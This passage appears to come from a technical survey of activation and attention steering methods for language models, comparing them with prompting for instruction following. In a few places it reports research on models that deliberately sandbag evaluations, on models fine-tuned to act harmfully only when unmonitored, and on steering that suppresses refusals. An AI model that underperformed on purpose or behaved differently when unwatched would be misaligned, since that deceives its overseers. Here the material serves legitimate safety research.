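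Separate evidence also indicates that a prompt does more than add one vector. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images with different questions, such as what topic a story is about and what emotion it expresses. They then fitted maps from the activations under one question to those under the other. The simplest map added a constant vector, the next also allowed rotation and uniform scaling, and a more flexible affine map allowed any linear mixing of the activation values plus a shift.

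They then put the mapped activations back into the model at one layer. Even the simple maps moved the answers towards those for the second question, but only the affine map and the more flexible nonlinear one came close to reproducing how the activations were arranged under that question. This makes sense because a constant vector moves every story by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged, but changing the question from topic to emotion should bring two sad stories closer together, even if one is about a career and the other about a holiday.

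PSR lies between a constant vector and a full affine map. Where the ReLU is active, the edit is $x + \alpha(w\cdot x + b)v$, an affine map that changes activations along only one direction. This may be why PSR handles a persona better than some format instructions. The comparison with Cheng and Kriegeskorte is loose because they switched between questions instead of adding an instruction, and they looked only at the last token of the prompt.

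### Prompts as evidence and vectors as prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect the two methods through probability. They treat a model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am playing a psychopath". Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while a steering vector changes the prior, meaning how probable the concept was before any evidence. In Bayes' rule, prior and evidence add up on the scale of log-odds:

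$$\log\frac{P(\text{concept})}{P(\text{not concept})} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

Here $b$ is the model's starting belief, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant $a$ sets how much steering counts, $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\delta$ makes each additional example count less than the one before.

For instance, suppose $b$ is −4, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5. With no examples and no steering, the probability of the behaviour is about 2%. Four examples raise the log-odds by 2 and the probability to 12%. A vector with $a\alpha = 2$ has the same effect without any examples. Although each intervention seems weak alone, using both brings the log-odds to zero and the probability to 50%. Without steering, reaching 50% would take 16 examples.

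Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with CAA vectors and up to 128 examples. The model answered yes or no to whether it would make statements typical of five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They fitted the four constants and predicted the model's average answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

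The formula gives one possible reason why a prompt and a vector often work better together, as in the format test and the original CAA study. It treats steering as a constant shift, which seems to conflict with the finding that prompts affect some tokens far more than others. However, Bigelow and colleagues measured only a single yes-or-no token, so their results couldn't show such variation. Yes-or-no answers are also a poor guide to free text, as the CAA results showed.

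The formula holds only over a limited range. When the steering was too strong, the answers drifted towards 50% even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The experiments also used example answers instead of written instructions, so they are weaker evidence about an instruction like "Answer formally".

### Steering only the first token

A prompt comes once, before the answer, while CAA adds its vector at every token of the answer. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) examine whether steering can also work when applied only once.

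They begin by proving that, for a single attention head, changing one existing token can have the same effect as adding a prompt token. The idea is to merge the two. Suppose the head gives the existing token $t$ a weight of $A$ before normalisation, and would give the added token $p$ a weight of $B$. A single token has the same effect as both if its weight is $A+B$ and its value is

$$\frac{A\,v_t + B\,v_p}{A+B}$$

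Moving the activation of $t$ a fraction $B/(A+B)$ of the way towards that of $p$ produces this value. A second shift, in a direction that changes the key but not the value, then brings the weight to $A+B$. The proof requires that such a direction exists.

The match is exact for one token reading from one head. For other tokens, the error can grow as their queries differ more from that token's query, and there may be no single push that works for all the heads in a layer. The proof therefore makes it plausible that a brief push can act like a prompt, but doesn't establish this for a whole model.

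The experiments use a simpler method, Prefix Steering, which applies a difference-in-means vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next four tokens. Zhu and Zhu tested it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less loss of accuracy on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) or on the mathematics problems. This fits the suggestion that CAA harms arithmetic partly because it disturbs every token of the working.

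In one example, steering only the last prompt token made OLMo 3 7B begin its reply with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. The rest of the refusal might follow from that first word alone. The mathematics tasks are harder to explain this way, because the format only appears after the model has written out its reasoning. The steered token's keys and values stay in the KV cache, so later tokens can attend to them, but the experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of the text already generated.

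Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, but steering did better on refusing harmful requests and giving the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to counteract this tendency. This is one of the few results in which an ordinary difference-in-means vector beats a prompt.

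The safety result needs more caution because Zhu and Zhu tested refusal only on harmful requests, so the steered models may also have refused more harmless ones. They also chose the steering strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the original accuracy on a small tuning set, which allows a fairly large loss of accuracy.

### A dial for following an instruction

Imitation can also give a developer something that a prompt lacks, which is a numerical setting for how closely to follow it. *DIAL* (2026) defines that setting with the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction:

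$$P_\alpha(y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{without}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\;P_{\text{with}}(y)^{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary prompted model, and at $\alpha = 2$ the instruction has more influence than it does in a prompt. Suppose the model is choosing between a formal word and a casual one, and the instruction raises the formal word's probability from 20% to 60%. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the probability is 38%, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is 90%. The log-odds of the formal word rise linearly with $\alpha$, as they do with steering strength in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

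Developers can use these probabilities directly, but this requires running the model twice for every token. *DIAL* instead trains a steering adapter, a small added network, to imitate them with one run per token. During training, the steered model writes answers at random strengths from 0.5 to 2, and each update moves its probabilities towards the target at every token. Training requires no example answers or judge. The adapter reads the instruction as text, so one adapter can handle instructions it did not see in training.

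For each token, the adapter computes a direction $u$ of length 1 and a threshold $\tau$, which depends on the strength. It pushes the activation only if the activation falls short of the threshold:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \max(0,\ \tau - u\cdot x)\,u$$

A further step can bring the activation back towards its original length. Like PSR, the method does not steer some tokens, but it can also choose a new direction at each token.

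On Gemma 2 9B, the concept score rose steadily from 0.20 at strength 0.5 to 1.42 at strength 2. Prompting the model to follow the instruction at a given level from 0 to 2 did not give comparable control. The adapter kept 96% to 99% of the model's normal output speed in vLLM, while running the model twice per token kept 41% to 86%.

However, the imitation is far from exact. At strength 1, where the adapter should match the prompt, it scored 0.757 on AxBench with the 9B model, while the prompt scored 1.049 in the same tests. The adapter reached 1.059 only at strength 2. All-layer PSR scored higher, at 1.120, but needs separate training for every concept. Combining *DIAL* at strength 1 with the prompt gave 1.198.

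On the original IFEval, a version of the adapter trained on a wider range of instructions reached at most 53.8% on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 72.8% for prompting. Using both at strength 1 gave 76.9%. At that strength, the combination beat prompting alone on five of six models and was 0.4 points behind on the sixth. Most of the requests in this test had also appeared in training, though without the matching instructions. The gains were similar on requests that had not appeared in training.

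## Steering for format instructions, and for several instructions at once

The format test in *Steer Like the LLM* comes from an earlier paper that used a simpler method. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made a separate steering vector for each instruction, such as "answer in lowercase letters only", by averaging over contrastive pairs. They also steered for two instructions at once, which is useful because developers usually want a reply to meet more than one requirement.

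### One direction, with a strength for each token

A contrastive pair in this method is the same request with and without an instruction. One version might be "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the other adds that the output must be valid JSON. The program records the residual stream at the last token of each input, just before the reply begins. It then takes the difference between the two versions in each pair, averages these differences over all the pairs, and scales the result to length 1 to get a direction $u$.

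The pairs contain no answers, so a language model can write them. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the instructions from IFEval's prompts and then add each format instruction to each remaining request. After they removed combinations that appeared in the test, they had about 450 examples per instruction.

The strength is not constant. For each activation $x$, the program computes

$$c = \bar z - x\cdot u, \qquad x \rightarrow x + c\,u$$

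where $\bar z$ is the average of $x\cdot u$ over inputs that contain the instruction. Because $u$ has length 1, the steered activation always has a component of exactly $\bar z$ along it. If $\bar z$ is 5, an activation with a component of 1 gets a push of 4, one already at 5 gets none, and one at 7 moves back by 2. This avoids CAA's problem of pushing just as hard when the behaviour is already present. But it also gives every token the same amount of the direction, which *Steer Like the LLM* criticises as unlike the uneven effect of a prompt.

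The program applies this edit at one layer, to every token. To choose the layer, Stolfo and colleagues tried several on held-out requests and rejected any that produced text with very low perplexity, which can be a sign of repetition. If no remaining layer improved accuracy, they left the model unsteered for that instruction, so the averages below include some instructions without steering.

### Better at lowercase than at titles

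Stolfo and colleagues tested format instructions on 163 IFEval prompts, using Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Without the written instruction, the unsteered models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for example by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the unsteered models scored between 60% and 90%, far better than with steering alone. Adding steering to the prompt noticeably improved compliance on two of the four models, but the improvement was statistically significant only on Phi-3.

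Part of the shortfall comes from the method, since trained PSR modules later did much better on an adapted version of this test.

The results also varied a lot by instruction. For lowercase and all capitals, steering alone gave Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B higher accuracy than the written instruction did. But steering did not help any model, at any layer, to answer with exactly one of three set phrases. A vector for putting a title in double angle brackets sometimes made the model write "<<<" over and over. One likely reason for the difference is that lowercase applies to every word, which suits adding a vector at every token, while a title should appear only once.

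To check quality, GPT-4o wrote up to five yes-or-no questions about each request and answered them for each reply. Steering lowered the share of "yes" answers by about as much as adding the written instruction did. But a few steered replies were much worse. Steering for capitals made Phi-3 repeat items in a list, and another steered reply listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen colonies.

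### Length limits and forbidden words

For length, Stolfo and colleagues built a conciseness vector from 50 requests with and without phrases such as "Be concise", and set its strength by hand. These are Phi-3's replies to a request for a film plot involving a dream, a fist fight and a superpower:

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
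| 40 | 1 | 23 |

Stolfo and colleagues then gave Phi-3 a written limit of between one and five sentences and added the conciseness vector at strength 20. Compliance improved significantly for all five limits, but this is an easy test for a conciseness vector because any reply below the limit passes. In a harder test, Phi-3 had to write an exact number of sentences, and the researchers made a separate vector for each number. Steering improved compliance significantly for four of the five numbers.

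They made a vector for each word by averaging the difference in activations between 20 requests with an instruction to include the word and the same requests without it. Their first attempt at excluding words failed. When they multiplied the vector for "don't use the word fish" by the unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring tokens included "fish", because the vector had captured the topic of fish along with the ban. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better. For example, Phi-3 used the word "steps" in a reply that was not supposed to contain "step". When steered, it wrote "guide" instead.

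### Vectors moved from a chat model to its base model

Stolfo and colleagues also took vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and added them to the base versions, which had no training in following instructions. This improved accuracy whether or not the prompt included the written instruction. In the 2B model, these vectors worked better than vectors made from the base model's activations.

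The vectors therefore carry over some of what fine-tuning added, without changing the base model's weights. This has limited practical use, because computing the vectors requires a fine-tuned version of the model, and a developer who has that version could usually just run it. But the result suggests that instruction tuning leaves the meaning of many directions intact.

### Instructions that contain a number or a phrase

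Setting up activation steering for a format instruction takes fairly little work, although critics often object that the method needs contrastive pairs for every new behaviour. The developer needs a few phrasings of the instruction, between 20 and 450 requests to attach them to, and some held-out requests with an automatic check for choosing the layer and strength.

Instructions with a variable part are a bigger problem, as they were for PSR. Suppose the pairs for "write several sections" ask for three sections in one case, five in another and so on. As a rough model, the difference for pair $i$ is $s + a_i$, where $s$ is what all the instructions share and $a_i$ depends on the number. The average over $N$ pairs is

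$$v = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i$$

The second term is the same whatever number the next user asks for.

The layer search results fit this explanation. Without the written instruction, steering at any single layer didn't help any of the four models write a given number of sections or end with a given sentence. With the instruction in the prompt, steering helped three of the four models on each task when tested on held-out requests, presumably because the text supplied the number or sentence and the vector only had to reinforce it.

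*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. In Stolfo and colleagues' plots, the differences for lowercase and for titles formed tight clusters, while those for closing sentences were scattered. Steering for titles still mostly failed, so agreement between pairs is not enough for steering to work.

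A developer could make a separate vector for each number or phrase, as Stolfo and colleagues did for words, but every new closing sentence would need a new vector. HyperSteer avoids this with a second network that produces a vector from a written description.

### Steering without a contrast

Contrastive pairs also depend on the model showing the behaviour when asked. If it doesn't follow the instruction, its activations contain little of that behaviour, which Stolfo and colleagues list as a likely cause of weak vectors. Other methods start from the output the developer wants and search for a vector that produces it.

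The simplest search uses a single example. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes using gradient descent to train a vector that raises or lowers the probability of one chosen text after one prompt. The test models had been fine-tuned to choose harmful options in fictional scenarios only when told that nobody was monitoring them. A vector trained on one monitored scenario made a model choose harmful options in other monitored scenarios. One example can therefore be enough to find a vector that generalises, at least for a behaviour the model has already learned through fine-tuning.

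In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) consider a model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test. An evaluator can't record the model's activations while it is trying to do well, but may have the correct answers. The paper's method, ActFlow, sets a target for each of $k$ multiple-choice questions, in which the correct letter scores 5 points above the highest-scoring wrong one. It then looks for one vector $x$ that, when added at a single layer, moves the scores on all $k$ questions towards their targets.

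The search proceeds in small steps. At each step, the program computes the Jacobian $J$, a table of how much each answer's score changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly, and uses it to solve

$$J\,\dot x = \dot\gamma$$

Here $\dot\gamma$ is the change in scores that the step should produce and $\dot x$ is the change to the vector. Forty four-choice questions give 160 equations, but an activation in Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 entries, so infinitely many vectors solve them. The shortest solution reaches the targets exactly. A version that uses only the five directions with the strongest effect on the scores misses the targets somewhat but did better on new questions in 16 of 18 comparisons. Tan, Le and Williams-King suspect that the weaker directions are specific to the training questions.

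ActFlow was tested on three models, each made to sandbag (deliberately underperform) once by a prompt and once by fine-tuning. With 40 labelled questions, ActFlow raised average accuracy on new questions from ARC-Easy, a science test, from 5% to 85%. LoRA fine-tuning reached 88% but trained about 3,000 times as many parameters. Without sandbagging, the models scored 92%.

This comes close to fine-tuning, but the task suits the method. Guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores 5% must be able to identify many of the right answers to avoid them. The vector only has to undo that avoidance. The answer is also a single letter, while a format has to hold over hundreds of tokens, which the experiments do not test.

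ActFlow's vectors were almost at right angles to the difference in means between honest and sandbagging activations, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05. Two unrelated directions can therefore produce the same behaviour, and a developer can't assume that a vector that works is the model's own representation of the concept. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports a similar result in Gemma 2 2B with 950 concepts and four steering methods. When Shukla broke the steering vectors down into SAE features, the features for the intended concept appeared in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time.

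### Merged and separate vectors

When instructions change from one reply to the next, a developer can switch vectors. Steering a model to follow several instructions in the same reply is harder. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024), an early test of this, used CAA vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: short-sightedness, wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy.

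They merged the five vectors into one by summing or averaging them, with or without weights, and then added or subtracted the result, for eight variants in total. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector generally lowered the score for opposition to immigration, and subtracting the vector raised it.

Adding each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth seeking changed about as much as when steered alone, while the effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect even alone. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell by only a couple of percentage points. Stolfo and colleagues used this approach to steer Phi-3 for format and length together, and for writing in lowercase while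 avoiding a forbidden word. Compliance improved on both instructions in each pair.

Geometry explains some of the trouble with merging. Averaging five vectors leaves each at a fifth of its strength. Summing them keeps each at full strength but makes a larger total push, and larger pushes do more damage. Five vectors of equal length at right angles add up to one 2.2 times as long. Vectors that are not at right angles also interfere with each other. Adding two unit vectors with cosine $\rho$ at strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ moves the activation by $\alpha + \beta\rho$ along the first. At equal strengths, a cosine of −0.5 halves the intended push along the first vector.

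Right angles do not remove every interaction, because the later layers are not linear. Let $f$ be any score that they compute from the activation, such as how strongly the model favours a particular word. For small pushes along $v$ and $w$, the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects is approximately

$$\alpha\beta\; v^{\top} H w$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. Doubling both strengths makes this term four times as large, so two vectors that combine well at low strengths can conflict at high ones. In the last layer, where token scores are dot products, $H$ is zero and effects simply add. Developers usually steer in the middle of the model, with many layers still to come.

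In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector for the reply's language with one for conciseness or one that suppresses refusals, adding the two vectors at different layers. They tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the others at layer 14.

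Steering for language and conciseness together generally scored below a prompt asking for both. One Llama 3.1 8B reply listed as a success was short and in German, but it contained the phrase "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit", which has two grammatical errors. Combining language steering with the refusal vector beat the prompt on all four models, though the prompt scored low because the prompted models often refused.

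Kang and colleagues suggest that steering vectors combine well if they are nearly orthogonal. All of their vectors were, though the ones for language and conciseness had a small positive cosine similarity in late layers. The evidence is thin because they compared only a few combinations, and the overlap appeared in later layers than the ones where they added the vectors.

### Gates that take the other vectors into account

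Another approach is to control when each vector acts. Conditional activation steering does this with a gate, like the one Siu and colleagues tested, that turns steering on only for prompts that resemble a reference. With several vectors, each can have its own gate, so that a JSON vector acts on requests for data and a formality vector on requests for letters. Vectors then interfere with each other in fewer replies, but this doesn't help when one reply has to be both formal and in German.

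Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, instead train a gate to set each vector's strength at every token and layer. The directions are ordinary differences in means and stay fixed. For attribute $a$, with direction $d_a$, the edit at each layer is

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \sum_a (w_a\cdot x + b_a)\,d_a$$

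Training adjusts only $w_a$ and $b_a$. A gate trained alone is trained only on activations steered by its own vector, but when several vectors are combined, it receives activations that other vectors have already changed. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore also train the gates together, with all the vectors switched on.

They paired nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as formal or informal and funny or serious, on nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of success on both attributes and, for most attributes, relevance:

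| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompt | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Steering did worse than prompting until the gates were trained together, which put it ten points ahead. Joint training also reduced the loss of accuracy on knowledge tests. Across two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with gates trained together and 41.6% with constant strengths. A seven-point loss is still substantial for a request as ordinary as a formal answer in German.

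Constant strengths may have performed worse than they could have, because that method added every vector at every layer, at a strength tuned for steering alone. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that choosing one layer per vector would have helped.

The comparison also includes K-Steering, described in *steering language models in multiple directions*. K-Steering trains a classifier to recognise several tones of voice from activations, then shifts the activations to raise the classifier's confidence that all those tones are present. The classifier's confidence did rise, but the method scored only 43.2 in Gurgurov and colleagues' test.

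Gates trained together work well for a fixed combination but are inconvenient when instructions change, because each combination needs its own training run and example replies that show all its attributes. With 20 possible instructions, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The gates carried over to six languages absent from training. A developer could freely mix gates that were trained separately, but these scored below the prompt. A prompt needs only one more sentence for each new instruction, and attention steering can emphasise the whole list. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) did this with ten instructions per prompt.

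### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's experiments challenge two ideas behind adding and scaling steering vectors, which Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. One is that a model represents features together by adding their vectors, and the other is that a longer vector means a stronger feature. In the experiments, one trained vector steered for four tasks at four strengths, and the sum of two working vectors steered for an unrelated third task.

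Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent to make the wanted replies more likely at the chosen strengths. The first vector steered for only one task at each strength, so increasing the strength produced a different behaviour rather than more of the same one. This is possible because the later layers can respond to a direction in a highly nonlinear way. The effect occurred in ordinary language models with ordinary steering tasks.

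Hewitt disputes the possible objection that vectors found by averaging are more natural than trained ones, arguing that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too and that trained vectors usually steer better. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" and show that the definition rules out such cases.

That reply is partly fair, but the two kinds of vector also differ in a way that does not depend on naturalness. Gradient descent searched a huge space for vectors that met a strange set of conditions. Averaging involves no such search, so it would produce a four-task vector only by coincidence. Stolfo and colleagues' conciseness vector, for example, shortened replies across a wide range of strengths, apart from one extra sentence at strength 10.

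However, adding averaged vectors together is not safe. Van der Weij and colleagues' merged vectors sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect, although they had not been trained to. There is a more direct reason for caution with trained vectors, since training a vector at one strength does not constrain its effect at another. RePS partly addresses this by varying the strength during training, and Gurgurov and colleagues' gates partly address it by training on the exact combination in use.

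## Steering attention towards instructions: PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost

Attention steering avoids the problem of combining vectors because all the instructions stay in the prompt as text. PASTA (2023) uses a search to pick a small set of attention heads, then raises the instruction span's share of attention in those heads. SpotLight and InstABoost (both 2025) raise it in every head, so they need no search.

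### One formula with three multipliers

All three methods come down to multiplying the instruction span's terms in the softmax by some factor $M$ relative to everything else, as Guardieiro and colleagues show. If the span's share of a head's attention was $\psi$, its new share is

$$\psi' = \frac{M\psi}{M\psi + 1 - \psi}$$

PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all tokens outside the span by $\alpha = 0.01$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which is the same as multiplying the span's weights by $M = 100$ before rescaling. InstABoost uses one value of $M$ everywhere. SpotLight intervenes only where the span's share of attention, $\psi$, is below a target $\psi_{\text{target}}$, usually 0.1. There it adds $\log(\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi)$ to the span's scores, so $M = \psi_{\text{target}}/\psi$.

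Suppose the span has a share of 0.02 and the target is 0.1. SpotLight's multiplier is 5, and the new share is $0.1/(0.1+0.98)$, or 0.093. It falls slightly short of the target because raising the span's terms also raises the total. InstABoost with a multiplier of 5 gives exactly the same result, but the two methods differ in other heads:

| Share before | PASTA, in its chosen heads | SpotLight, target 0.1 | InstABoost, multiplier 5 |
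|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

SpotLight makes its largest changes in heads that give the instruction almost no attention, while InstABoost hardly changes those heads. In a head that already gives the instruction 20% of its attention, SpotLight does nothing, but InstABoost cuts the share going to everything else from 80% to 44%. PASTA makes much larger changes than either, but only in the heads selected for steering.

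### PASTA and the search for heads

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compares PASTA to the bold and italic type that writers use to show what matters. Putting asterisks or quotation marks around the important words did not have this effect on the models tested, LLaMA 7B and GPT-J. When asked for an answer in JSON, a structured data format, LLaMA produced valid JSON in 60% of cases, but in only 19% when the instruction had asterisks around it.

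PASTA selects attention heads by steering each one alone and measuring how well the model does on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks. It keeps the heads that rank near the top on all four tasks. LLaMA 7B has 1,024 heads, so this takes about four million test runs. Steering between 50 and 100 heads gave the best results.

Averaged over the four tasks, LLaMA scored 67.3% with a plain prompt, 73.5% with three worked examples in the prompt, and 95.5% with PASTA. When Zhang and colleagues excluded the test task from the search, PASTA averaged 85.9%, which is a fairer estimate of what a developer would get on a new task. These are old models that weren't trained to follow instructions, which put prompting at an unusual disadvantage.

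The marked text can also be a fact rather than an instruction. In one task, the prompt contained a person's old and new professions, followed by a question about the person's profession. Even when the search included no examples of this task, LLaMA preferred the new fact to the old one in 99% of cases if the new fact was marked, compared with 59% for a plain prompt.

PASTA also showed early signs of a problem that later methods share. On the JSON task, steered models followed the formatting instruction but lost track of the text they were supposed to format. Without task-specific profiling, the share of valid JSON rose from 60% to 88%, but the share of correct answers inside the JSON fell from 55% to 49%. Even when profiling included the task, GPT-J wrote valid JSON 92% of the time but got the answer right only 19% of the time.

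Steering all the heads made LLaMA worse at the JSON task than no steering at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing heads is essential, which seems to contradict the success of SpotLight and InstABoost, which steer every head. The multiplier probably explains most of the difference. A factor of 100 in every head leaves little attention for the rest of the prompt, while the later methods use much smaller factors or stop at a target share of attention.

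### SpotLight's results on seven models

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on models from four families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They used a target of 0.1 throughout. Besides IFEval, they used ManyIFEval, which has 1,000 prompts with ten instructions each. The figures are the percentages of prompts for which the reply satisfied every instruction:

| Model | IFEval, unsteered | IFEval, PASTA | IFEval, SpotLight | Ten instructions, unsteered | Ten instructions, SpotLight |
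|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 42 | 53 | 15 | 19 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 32 | 40 | 10 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50 | 54 | 20 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 44 | 51 | 16 | 23 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41 | 42 | 48 | 16 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 54 | 20 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 52 | 55 | 21 | 28 |

SpotLight improved every model's score on both tests. On IFEval, the average gain was about 8 points, or 18% of the unsteered score. The paper's text gives an average of 26%, but only Qwen2.5 3B gained that much. When given ten instructions, models still rarely followed all of them, but the average share of instructions followed rose from 58% to 67%.

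Venkateswaran and Contractor's unsteered IFEval scores are strangely low. They got 42% from Llama 3.1 8B, while Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, got 73.5% from the same model without steering. Both teams had a language model rewrite the prompts so that the instructions formed a separate list, but Kang and Kim found that their rewriting lowered the score by less than a point. Kang and Kim's scoring was also slightly stricter. It isn't clear what went wrong, but a low starting score leaves more room for improvement. In Kang and Kim's tests, SpotLight at the same target added only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 on Qwen2.5 7B. It made almost no difference on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and lowered the score by about a point on two smaller models.

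Long conversations are a more natural use for SpotLight. As a conversation grows, a head's attention is spread over more tokens, so the share on an instruction at the top tends to shrink. SpotLight counteracts this by setting a minimum share. Venkateswaran and Contractor built 300 five-turn dialogues with five instructions given once at the start. Accuracy dropped by an average of 18.2% over the five turns without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight. For Granite, SpotLight reduced the drop from 22.1% to 6.3%.

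A simpler remedy, however, is to repeat the instructions at every turn, which limited the unsteered model's drop in accuracy to about 5%. SpotLight also improved results when combined with this repetition, so a developer can use both.

SpotLight can also mark facts. In a test where each question comes with ten paragraphs, only two of which contain the information needed, marking the supporting facts raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 50% to 55%. This is limited evidence about ordinary use, because the benchmark's labels identified the facts to mark. A user who already knew which sentences mattered could delete the others instead.

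Steering added 3% to 33% to the time per reply, on a single GPU without batching or other optimisations. The slowdown is greater relative to software already optimised for speed, because that software never stores the attention weights that these methods edit. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that attention steering took 2.4 times the normal time per token.

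### InstABoost and the theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues proposed a theory of why InstABoost's extra attention helps and when it should stop helping. They treat each part of the prompt as a source of rules. "Answer formally" supplies a rule about wording, and "Why is the sky blue?" supplies rules about sunlight and air. At each step, an idealised attention layer sums the outputs of the rules that apply, weighted by attention, and a new fact enters the model's state only if its total passes a threshold.

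Suppose $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply, all with equal scores. InstABoost adds a constant $B$ to the scores of the instruction rules, so its multiplier is $M = e^B$. Each instruction rule then gets a weight of $M/(mM+k)$, and every other rule gets $1/(mM+k)$. For another rule to override the instruction, it now has to be stronger than before by a factor of about

$$\frac{mM+k}{m+k}$$

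With two instruction rules, eight others and a multiplier of 5, this is 18/10, or 1.8. With a multiplier of 20 it is 4.8.

The same factor also weakens rules that the reply depends on, because the $k$ other rules include innocent questions as well as conflicting requests. If the multiplier is too large, the facts in the user's question no longer pass the threshold, and the reply follows the instruction without answering the question. Guardieiro and colleagues call this over-focus.

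The formula also suggests that a fixed boost has less effect in long contexts. If 98 other rules apply instead of eight, a multiplier of 5 makes the instruction only 1.08 times as hard to override. SpotLight's multiplier would grow as the instruction's share fell, which may make it better suited to long dialogues, but none of these papers compares the two methods on long dialogues.

To check the theory, Guardieiro and colleagues used a small model trained to apply logical rules. They added text designed to make it forget a fact or ignore a rule, and repeated that text until it worked. Larger boosts required more repetitions, as the theory predicted. On ordinary inputs, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.6% without a boost to 99.3% with a multiplier of about 12. The experiment therefore supports the part of the theory about resistance but gives little evidence for the part about over-focus.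 The theory's idealised layer also differs greatly from a real one, where the scores are not equal and much of what a prompt conveys isn't a logical rule.

### Comparing InstABoost with prompts and steering vectors

The main experiments cover 15 tasks on Llama 3 8B. Two of them concern getting round refusals. These are average success rates on the other thirteen, where the activation steering column takes the best of five methods for each group:

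| Tasks | Written instruction | Activation steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing six emotions | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Seeking power or wealth (four tasks) | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Answering factual questions (two tasks) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The written instruction beat activation steering in every group, which agrees with AxBench. InstABoost improved on the instruction for emotions and for the power-seeking and wealth-seeking personas, and made no real difference to the other two groups. Although Guardieiro and colleagues say that it never did worse than the instruction alone, it scored 0.02 lower on toxicity, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 test prompts.

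InstABoost improved results for emotions that the prompt alone often failed to produce. The instruction alone produced a fearful reply in 50% of cases and a joyful one in 38%, and InstABoost raised these rates to 92% and 66%. For disgust and surprise, the prompt already worked nearly every time, which left little room for improvement. Joy was also the only emotion for which activation steering clearly did best, with a difference-in-means vector reaching 90%.

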